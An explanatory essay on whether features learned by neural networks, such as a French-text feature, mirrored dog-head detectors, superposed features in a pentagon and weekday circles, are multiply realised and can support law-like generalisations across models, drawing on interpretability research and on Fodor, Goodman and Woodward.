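# Multiple realisation and lawful generalisation about learned neural network features

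## What is a learned feature, and what would a law about it be?

Mechanistic interpretability explains the outputs of neural networks by examining and altering the numbers inside them. Researchers in the field often speak of "the same feature" in two networks that have no weights in common, such as an edge detector in two image classifiers or a marker for French text in two language models. Philosophers of science have debated a similar way of speaking about minds and brains for decades. If different networks do the same job with different internal states, can a general statement about the feature still work as a scientific law does, so that finding that it holds in some networks gives reason to expect it to hold in others? Or does the shared name only group unrelated mechanisms? The answer depends on what "feature" and "law" mean, and researchers use "feature" for two different things.

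### Units, directions and training runs

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored numbers called weights, and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector. Each coordinate of that list is a unit, which most of the literature calls a neuron. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

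For each input, a layer with a thousand units produces an activation vector, which is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted mixture of units, and a single number measures how far an activation vector extends along it. Each unit is itself a direction, the one along its own axis. Whether these axes are special depends on the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that a nonlinear step applied to each coordinate separately sets the unit directions apart from all others, which makes it reasonable to ask what one unit responds to. The residual stream, the running total of layer outputs in a transformer language model, has no such step, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. Even where units are special, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated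 things, so researchers mostly look for directions.

A training run starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A language model's loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. The seed is the random number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds end with different weights, and unit 412 in one has no special connection with unit 412 in the other.

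### Two uses of "feature"

"Feature" commonly refers either to a part of the model, such as a unit or a direction, or to a property of the input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) matches this to philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that represents) and its content (the thing represented). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) treats a feature as a property of the input that most humans would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally bears on it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses separate terms: the "feature" is a pattern in the input, the "feature vector" is the direction that encodes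 it in a layer, and the "feature activation" is how strongly it is present.

Here a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses. The feature's realiser in a given network is the internal state that represents it. If a feature were instead defined as a direction in one network's activation space, it would make no sense to ask whether the same feature has many realisers.

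Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate three criteria from earlier work by Harding for testing whether a network represents and uses a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property that a simple classifier can extract. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance on the relevant task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible: if an experimenter copies the relevant activations into the network while it processes an input without the property, the network should become more likely to treat that input as having it.

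### The example of French text

A feature for "this text is French" is one of the simplest features in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues looked for it in single units. They took passages in various languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, averaged each unit's activation over a passage, and searched for units that would let a classifier identify the language. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia language model, they found a unit that was active almost only on French. Fixing it at zero raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and left other texts nearly unaffected. This is good evidence that the unit carries information about whether a text is French and that the model uses that information.

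It is less clear what the unit represents. In other languages, it also responded to French names and to tokens strongly associated with France, and Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard it would be to prove that it has only one meaning. It is also unclear whether such a state tracks French words or French text. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences that switch language at the final noun. A French noun alone strongly activated the internal direction linked to French, but the same noun activated it much less at the end of a Spanish sentence, so the surrounding text matters as well as the word. That the state represents "this text is French" is still a hypothesis, which a researcher has to check in each network. Two networks could respond alike to French prose but differently to the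 word "Marseille".

The candidate law about this feature is that when it is active, the network raises the probability that the next word is French. Because this law doesn't refer to specific units, layers or weights, it could be true of many networks, unlike a statement about one unit of Pythia.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

The French unit is a fortunate case. To find directions that do not line up with units, researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If $x$ is an activation vector with $N$ coordinates, the SAE computes $M$ numbers from it, with $M$ much larger than $N$, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

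$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each of the $M$ numbers is either zero or positive. The second is the decoder, which adds up the columns $d_1, \dots, d_M$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each multiplied by its number $f_j(x)$. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following quantity small over a large stock of activation vectors:

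$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active entry, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Designers usually limit the length of the columns too, since an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the columns, without making the activations sparser. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest entries, or set to zero every entry below a learned threshold. A latent is one dictionary element, the direction $d_j$ together with its activation $f_j$. Many papers call the latent itself a "feature", which is the internal use of the word.

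A latent is only a candidate for a feature's realiser. The loss does not depend on what the network goes on to do with $x$, so a low loss shows that the latents describe the activation vectors economically but does not test whether the network uses them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that the training objective does not establish that the sparse description is unique, and that automatically written descriptions of latents can score well even on random structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also observe that a researcher who chooses an SAE has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active.

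Wrong candidates are common in practice. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) ran 100 sentences in each of five languages through Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and kept the latents that were active on every sentence of a given language. Nearly all of these latents were also active on random strings of tokens, and excluding those typically left fewer than five per language. Many of the latents active on a language's text responded to things like punctuation and whitespace, and did nothing to promote that language's words.

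The surviving latents did better under causal tests. Wong and colleagues used directional ablation, which removes from $x$ its component along a latent's direction ($x' = x - \hat{d}\hat{d}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{d}$ is $d$ at unit length). Ablating the top two latents for a language raised the loss on text in that language and hardly affected other languages, but ablating the English latents had almost no effect even on English. Deng and colleagues had earlier done the same with French latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The loss rose most on French text and barely at all on Japanese, but it rose noticeably on Spanish in some layers. In six layers the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents, so it presumably realises something broader than French there. Even a latent that passes every test may be one of several states that represent the same concept. *Understanding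 AI from the Inside* gives this caution about every direction of this sort.

### Realisation and projectibility

In philosophy, a lower-level state realises a higher-level kind when it implements that kind in a particular system. Philosophers dispute how to analyse the relation further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. A higher-level kind is multiply realised when lower-level states of different kinds implement it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Two human hippocampi are not different kinds of realiser just because they differ cell by cell, and two French directions are not automatically different kinds just because their coordinates differ.

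Higher-level descriptions can capture regularities that lower-level ones miss. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1. We can predict this from what the person saw, knows and intends, whereas a description of nerves and muscles covers only one of the countless physical ways in which someone might learn the number, notice the accident and press the button. Jerry Fodor used multiple realisation to argue that sciences such as psychology have their own laws. The candidate law about French is similar to Pylyshyn's prediction, except that the lower-level description is of the network's weights instead of nerves and muscles.

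But a shared description is not enough to predict the next case. Nelson Goodman gave two examples in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to think the next piece will. Finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think the next man is. The two inferences look logically alike, and the difference lies in the predicates. Goodman called a predicate projectible when observed instances give reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. Suppose researchers find the French feature in twenty networks, and activating it promotes French words in each. Whether this gives reason to expect the same in the twenty-first network depends on whether "has an active French feature" is like "is copper" or like "is a man in this room".

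### Three grades of lawfulness

An accidental regularity holds in the cases at hand but gives no reason to expect the same in others. If every French passage in a test set happened to come from parliamentary debates, and no other passage did, a latent for parliamentary language would be active on exactly the French passages. It would not be active on French text of other kinds, such as recipes.

A hedged generalisation tolerates exceptions but supports counterfactuals, meaning that it has implications for cases nobody has observed or brought about. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a test that suits neural networks unusually well. A generalisation relating $X$ to $Y$ is invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes to change $X$, at least over some range of changes and background conditions. Invariance comes in degrees, so a generalisation may break down at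 the extremes and still explain what happens within its range. In the French case, the test is to raise or lower the realiser's activation directly, without changing the input text, and see whether the probability of French next words rises or falls with it.

Intervening on language features can change the language a model writes in, but only within limits. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that activating the latents for a language in Llama 3.2 1B can shift the output toward that language, though the text may also get worse. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that intervening on a small set of language features in a model's final layers changed the output language. These results also bear on the misrepresentation criterion, since the model ends up writing in a language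 its input did not call for. But when a French passage is followed by a request for an English translation, the French feature should be active somewhere in the network while the next words come out in English. The size of the effect also varies. Silencing one unit raised the small Pythia model's loss on French by 8%, while Gurnee and colleagues report a rise of only 0.2% from silencing a similar unit in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The candidate law therefore gives the direction of a change but not its size, and it needs an "other things being equal" clause. That clause is acceptable as long as someone can specify beforehand which other things matter. Otherwise any exception could be explained away.

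A strict law has no exceptions and no such clause. Some truths about a single network are strict, because its weights and input together determine its output probabilities. But these truths concern one set of weights and don't carry over to a network with different weights. A strict law about the French feature is therefore too much to expect, and it remains an open question whether the feature supports hedged generalisations that apply at all widely.

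Evidence also comes in grades. Joshi and colleagues use a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations support claims of association, interventions support claims about the effects of a change, and the third rung concerns what would have happened on a particular input if an activation had been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. In their example, a successful intervention on a model's refusal of harmful requests shows that changing the chosen activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new ways of tricking the model. By that standard, an ablation on French text in one network distinguishes the hedged generalisation from the accident only for that network and those texts.

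### Four scopes

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture (the design and size of the network), initial parameters and training data, and notes that the choice of prompts could be a further dimension. A claim about a feature therefore has four possible scopes, depending on which of these varies.

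| Scope | What varies | What the French law would then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the text given to one network | its French feature promotes French words in recipes and contracts as well as in parliamentary debates |
| Seeds | starting weights and data order | every rerun of the same training develops such a feature, with the same effect |
| Architectures | design and size | so do larger networks and networks of another design |
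| Training data | what the network learned from | so do networks that saw French in other proportions or in other company |

The first scope is easy to overlook because it involves only one network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as part of any mechanistic explanation, which is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. The other three scopes are independent of one another, and a study of several networks may not make clear which of them it has tested. Wong and colleagues steered three models, two from the Gemma 3 family and Llama 3.1 8B, toward twelve languages including French. Gemma and Llama differ in both design and training data, so success in both is encouraging but doesn't show which of the two differences is harmless. It also gives no evidence about seeds, because each model comes as a single released set of weights. *Start Making Sense(s)*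 (2025), on how language models handle ambiguous words, separates the scopes more cleanly by repeating its experiments on other seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and its interpretability analyses on a 410-million-parameter one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varies the data by training models on different mixtures of English and other languages, and finds shared multilingual representations even where no language dominated.

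A law can also hold across seeds for when a component appears in training, but not for where it appears in the network. Trott followed a simple component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, through nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at almost the same point in training, after roughly a thousand steps, but in different places in the network.

Few interpretability researchers study one network for its own sake. Trott describes the field as "nomothetic", meaning that it seeks general truths. Yet all of its evidence comes from particular model instances, and it has no settled account of which other instances a finding covers. Software that could quickly analyse each new model would lighten the problem, but Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of the results. Chris Olah and colleagues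 expressed an early hope for general findings in 2020, when they imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could observe and catalogue across models. They wrote that if features did not recur across models, the field would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

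## How can a feature be spread over many units and still be one thing?

Researchers have to identify a feature in one network before they can find the same feature in another. This is hard because networks rarely have a separate unit for each feature. Several units may each detect one version of a feature. A feature may also be a pattern across many units, some of which may help represent unrelated features too. If "the dog-head feature" refers to such a scattered collection of unit states, it is fair to ask in what sense it is one thing.

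### Dog heads facing left and right

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred kinds of dog. One of its units responds to a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing. They followed the weights back from this unit and found two mirrored pathways running through three layers. Units in one pathway respond to heads facing left, units in the other respond to heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. The final unit receives positive input from both. The paper calls this pattern "unioning over cases".

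In the layers before the final unit, then, the realiser of "dog head" is a disjunction: either the left-facing units are active or the right-facing ones are. The units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side, whereas a cruder circuit could respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Parts of heads also influence the final unit by more direct routes, outside these two pathways. The evidence comes from reading the weights and looking at what activates each unit. Olah and colleagues left the test of editing the weights for later.

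Another unit of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This is a disjunction too, but nothing suggests that it amounts to one property. Images optimised to activate the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shape in common. The glossary of *Zoom In* counts both units as "multifaceted", because each responds to several different cases, but only the second as "polysemantic". To tell whether a unit's cases form one property, one has to look at how later layers respond to them as well as at what activates the unit. The network uses "dog head" as one property if later layers respond alike to left-facing and right-facing heads. It has to separate cats from cars again if the two have different effects later on.

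### Many units, one direction

In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries the feature. The simplest such pattern is a direction. Let $h$ be a layer's activation vector and $v$ a direction in the same space. The dot product gives the strength of the feature:

$$v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_Nh_N$$

A unit in the next layer computes a sum of this form before applying its nonlinearity, so it can read off the feature in a single step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give this as one reason to expect networks to represent features by directions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

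In a layer with four units, the activation vectors $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ and $(½, ½, ½, ½)$ all give a reading of 1 along the direction $v = (½, ½, ½, ½)$. Describing the realiser in terms of units takes an endless list ("the first unit is at 2 and the rest at 0, or the second and fourth are at 1 and the rest at 0, or ..."), because infinitely many activation vectors give the same reading. Describing it in terms of directions takes only the condition $v \cdot h = 1$. A later unit whose weights are $v$ responds identically to every vector that meets this condition, so the shorter description also picks out what makes a difference to that unit. The dog-head circuit has the same form, since the weights into the final unit amount to a direction with positive entries for both left-facing and right-facing units.

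It can be hard to guess which features a network uses. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Neel Nanda describes a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers could recover the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the network's activations, but only with a nonlinear classifier, so there seemed to be no direction for "this square is black". Chris Olah suggested that the network might be using different features that did have directions. Nanda then found directions for whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. In these terms, "black" is a disjunction of the mover's colour when Black is to move and the opponent's colour when White is. Changing the activations along these directions led the network to play moves that were legal on the altered board. Olah made his suggestion before Nanda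 found the directions, so it wasn't just a convenient redescription of a known result.

Redescribing something as a single direction doesn't show that it is one feature, because someone can define a direction for "cat plus car" as easily as one for "cat". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a mathematical reason to prefer some directions to others. They assume that every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary of $M$, that one can recover the weights from the sum, and that the inputs combine features in enough different ways. They then prove that no other dictionary can describe the same activation vectors exactly with fewer directions per input, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ directions for some inputs. They compare this with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins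 the word "sidewalktree". That person needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own, so the new vocabulary saves nothing.

This gives a sense in which "cat" and "car" belong in the dictionary but "cat plus car" doesn't. However, the theorem assumes that such a dictionary exists, which is the point in dispute. In practice, a sparse autoencoder can split a broad feature into narrower ones as its dictionary grows.

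A feature may also involve separate directions for reading and writing. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat each latent as a pair of directions, one that the encoder reads from the activation vector and one that the decoder writes back. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reading directions of many early-layer latents line up with particular input tokens, while the writing directions of many late-layer latents line up with output tokens. Liu and Deng set individual latents of the second kind to zero and measured the change in the network's score for the associated token. Across layers of this model and Gemma 2 9B, the score changed more than it did when a comparison latent was removed in 88 to 100% of comparisons. The $v$ in $v \cdot h$ therefore only covers detection. An active feature's effect on later layers depends on its writing direction, which need not match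 $v$.

### Storing five features in two dimensions

A unit in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. This mixing can't be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs, since the network had already separated them. Olah and colleagues called it superposition. They proposed that it saves units, and that later layers can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't occur together.

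Spreading features over units is harmless by itself. A layer of four units has room for four perpendicular directions, each involving all four units. Every unit would then be polysemantic, but each direction could be read without any interference from the others. Superposition begins when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so that some directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues turned the 2020 conjecture into a small network that they could analyse completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $h = Wx$, which has fewer than $n$ coordinates, and then tries to recover it:

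$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Multiplying out $W^{\top}Wx$ shows what happens to each feature before the ReLU:

$$\text{reading}_i = (w_i \cdot w_i)\,x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i$$

The sum in the middle is interference from other features. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ perpendicular directions. Without the ReLU, storing an extra feature always adds at least as much error through interference as it removes, so the best network stores the $m$ most important features and drops the rest.

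When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes any negative interference with the others, and a negative bias $b$ can remove small positive interference too. Interference is still a problem when several features are active together, but sparsity makes this rare. With five features, each independently active 5% of the time, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs and two or more on about 2%.

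Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

The pentagon's five directions have length 1 and lie 72° apart, numbered in order around the circle. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours (72°) and −0.809 for the others (144°). A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference between neighbours. The table gives the readings for features at full strength, first without the bias and then after the bias and the ReLU.

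| Active features | Stage | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dot product | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 | output | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | dot product | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | output | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | dot product | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

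When feature 1 is active alone, the network outputs only feature 1, but at 0.691 instead of 1. Trained networks compensate by lengthening the vectors. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the output for a lone feature at full strength is exactly 1, and the outputs for its neighbours are 0. A feature with a strength below 0.309 still produces no output.

When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network's output shows neither of them and instead shows feature 2, which is absent. The vector $w_1 + w_3$ equals $0.618\,w_2$, which feature 2 alone would also produce at a strength of 0.618. Even a better readout in later layers couldn't distinguish the two inputs.

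The neighbouring features 1 and 2 cause no such problem, and both come out at 1. The angles between features determine which combinations fail, and training adjusts those angles to the data. Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together end up perpendicular if there is room and close together if there isn't, while features that exclude each other tend to end up pointing in opposite directions. If InceptionV1 stores cars and dogs in a similar way, it should go wrong on inputs such as a photograph of a dog leaning out of a car window.

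The generalisation "Feature 1's reading is positive when feature 1 is strongly present" has exceptions in the pentagon, but anyone who knows the angles can predict that they will occur on inputs that also contain feature 3 or feature 4. The generalisation therefore meets the demand that a hedge be specifiable in advance, though philosophers disagree about how much the laws of the special sciences may leave to such hedges.

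Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the tidy geometry would. Later work has kept the idea and some of the caution. Liu and Deng, for example, write that superposition "likely explains" why so many units are polysemantic.

### Why rules about single units fail

The pentagon also shows why generalisations about units can fail. If feature 1 lies along the axis of the first of the two units, that unit's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. The rule "if the first unit is active, feature 1 is present" fails whenever feature 2 or 5 occurs alone. Silencing the unit disturbs all five features, so a loss of performance on feature 1 wouldn't show that the unit was dedicated to it.

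If we turn the whole pentagon by 90°, the first unit, which used to respond most strongly to feature 1, no longer responds to it. But the network's outputs stay the same, because they depend only on the products $w_i \cdot w_j$, and rotation leaves these unchanged: if $O$ is a rotation, then $(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$. The rotation therefore makes a rule about the first unit false without changing what the network does, but rules about the angles between features still hold. This gives us a reason other than human convenience to state generalisations in terms of directions.

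The argument is weaker in layers where a nonlinear step acts on each unit separately, because a rotation there generally changes the outputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a version of their network with a ReLU on the compressed layer and found that features lined up with units in an orderly way. Many units each represented one feature when inputs were dense, more became polysemantic as inputs became sparser, and some networks contained both kinds. So the unit for French in the small Pythia model is not an anomaly. A researcher who finds such a unit can generalise about it within that network, but would be wrong to assume that units in general behave like this.

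Correlations in the training data influence which features share dimensions, so the features in a polysemantic unit need not be a random assortment. Networks trained on similar data might therefore group some of the same features together. A generalisation about such groupings would be as much about the training data as about the units.

Units with several meanings make a network's workings much harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if one unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. In 2020 they hoped that researchers would find a way to "unfold" networks into pure features. Researchers now routinely use sparse autoencoders to look for directions instead of units, but interference also affects the weights that connect features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call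 this a central issue in moving from explaining a network's output on one example to explaining how it works in general. It was their main motivation for studying single examples.

### Features that need several dimensions

In the pentagon each feature has one direction and one strength, but days of the week don't fit this scheme well. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the activations for the days lie around a circle, in calendar order, in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Both models also have a circle for the months, and GPT-2 has one for the years of the twentieth century.

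If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle, neighbouring days are about 51° apart. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.623, along the direction that points to Monday, so we can't use that value to tell the day after Monday from the day before. A tilted direction could separate all seven days, but a step of one day would then change the value by different amounts at different points in the week. In two dimensions, "two days later" is the same rotation of about 103° from any starting day.

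Two dimensions might still be only two ordinary features side by side, so Engels and colleagues give a test. A representation is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as when each dog breed has its own dimension. Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a representation comes to each. By both measures, the weekday circle looks less reducible than typical groups of latents.

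Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE latents whose directions are similar. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two latents at once to describe a point on the circle, so it tends to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. A researcher who examined these latents one at a time would again see a disjunction (Monday, or Tuesday, or Wednesday) where the network may have a single structure. Here, describing subspaces instead of single directions unifies the list. Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis accordingly, so that an activation vector is a sum of many features, each with a few dimensions of its own, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. They also report interventions indicating that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward a number of days.

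Researchers have since described many concepts as manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces in activation space. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) lists such work on numbers, colours, places and beliefs. Some researchers move a network's activations along a fitted curve to change its behaviour, and some treat the manifold as the object to discover. But they observe only a finite set of points and draw the curve between them. The pentagon's five points also lie on a circle, and the stretches between them don't represent anything further. The question for the weekday circle is whether a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents anything in the network.

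Gupta and colleagues tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. At an early layer, they moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on a late layer and on the output. The steps had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. They also mapped how sensitive the late layer was to small changes in the early one, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, each surrounding one day and extending outward like a spoke. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B and, less uniformly, in GPT-2 XL.

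Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had reported that early hours shift a day's representation toward the previous day and late hours toward the next, which would make sense if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found shifts in the same directions, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved the representation about as far. Steering the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while steering it along a time-of-day direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. Neither sentences expressing uncertainty between two days nor tens of thousands of excerpts from ordinary web text filled the gaps.

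On this evidence, the weekday circle supports generalisations about seven states and their order, but not about the positions between them. Seven discrete states fit more easily than a continuous ring into a dictionary of single directions, like the one Peng and colleagues assume. But a bare list of seven directions would leave out the calendar order, which makes the rotation useful for arithmetic. The result also depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered near the output instead of near the input, behaviour changed more smoothly, much as an earlier study had found. They don't claim that other manifolds are discrete, and some represent continuous quantities, such as degrees of belief. They also cite a 2026 finding that a network can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its computation, so the shape alone doesn't show that a feature meets the condition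 of use.

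## Does Fodor's argument show that multiply realised features can have laws?

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that a genuine law doesn't need a single lower-level kind beneath it. If it did, a law about French features would be in doubt, because the French directions in two networks are lists of coordinates with no obvious resemblance. The special sciences are the sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics. Fodor accepted that every event they describe is a physical event, but denied that their kinds have to match the kinds of physics.

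### What a reduction requires

Fodor starts with a law of some special science:

$$S_1x \rightarrow S_2x$$

We can read this as "all $S_1$ situations bring about $S_2$ situations". Reducing it to physics takes three more laws. Two of them are bridge laws, which link a predicate of the special science to a predicate of physics. The other is a law of physics that connects the two physical predicates:

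$$S_1x \Leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \Leftrightarrow P_2x, \qquad P_1x \rightarrow P_2x$$

Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example of an everyday law that can be derived from chemistry. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify each kitchen kind with exactly one chemical kind: baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂. They then derive the cooks' law from the chemistry.

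Fodor thought that most special sciences are not like this, and his example was Gresham's law. Under Gresham's law, people who have two coins of the same face value spend the one with less precious metal and keep the other. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills and some signing a cheque, so a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive". Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who, at the end of history, finds a physical predicate that was true of all monetary exchanges and nothing else. Even that predicate wouldn't supply a bridge law, because a law also has to cover exchanges that could have happened but never did.

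Fodor expected the same of psychology. Nervous systems may achieve one psychological end by many neurological means, and a computer without neurons might satisfy psychological predicates. If so, he wrote, progress in computer simulation could refute the traditional idea of the unity of science. He added that nobody had intended that idea to depend on the work of early AI researchers like Newell, Shaw and Simon.

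### A list in place of a bridge law

Fodor's alternative is to let the bridge statement be a list, where $\lor$ means "or":

$$Sx \Leftrightarrow P_1x \lor P_2x \lor \dots \lor P_nx$$

Every event of kind $S$ is then identical with an event that satisfies one of the physical predicates. Fodor takes this to be true but not a law, since the predicates together do not form a kind in physics. Separate physical laws underlie the special-science law, and each leads from one realiser of $S_1$ to some realiser of $S_2$.

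A reductionist can object that we could simply join these separate laws together. If $P_1$ brings about $P^*_1$, and $P_2$ brings about $P^*_2$, then "$P_1$ or $P_2$" brings about "$P^*_1$ or $P^*_2$". This seems to be a physical law that could replace the original one. Fodor agrees that the combined statement is true but denies that it is a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants synthesise carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but he doesn't think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Anyone who disagrees and counts all such combinations as laws can no longer identify kinds as the things that laws are about, and Fodor knew of no other way to identify them.

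### The French feature in Fodor's scheme

Let $x$ be one occasion on which a network processes a token. In network $i$, let $h_i$ be the activation vector at some layer, $w_i$ the direction that represents French, and $\theta_i$ a threshold. $P_ix$ then means that $x$ occurs in network $i$ and $w_i \cdot h_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$.

The effect also has various realisers. Different models can divide text into different tokens, so a researcher has to list the French tokens separately for each vocabulary. $P^*_ix$ means that $x$ occurs in network $i$ and the total probability of the tokens on that network's French list rises.

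| Statement | What it claims about French | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1x \rightarrow S_2x$ | In any network, an active French feature raises the probability that the next word is French | The candidate law, which needs a hedge |
| $S_1x \Leftrightarrow P_1x$ | The French feature is active exactly when the reading along network 1's French direction exceeds its threshold | False as soon as a second network has a French feature |
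| $S_1x \Leftrightarrow P_1x \lor \dots \lor P_nx$ | The French feature is active when the reading exceeds the threshold in network 1, or in network 2, and so on up to network $n$ | True of these $n$ networks if researchers have found the right directions, but no help with the next network |
| $P_ix \rightarrow P^*_ix$ | In network $i$, a reading above the threshold raises the probability of French tokens | Testable by intervention, one network at a time |
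| $P_1x \lor \dots \lor P_nx \rightarrow P^*_1x \lor \dots \lor P^*_nx$ | All $n$ results in one sentence | True if each result is, but not a law on Fodor's view |

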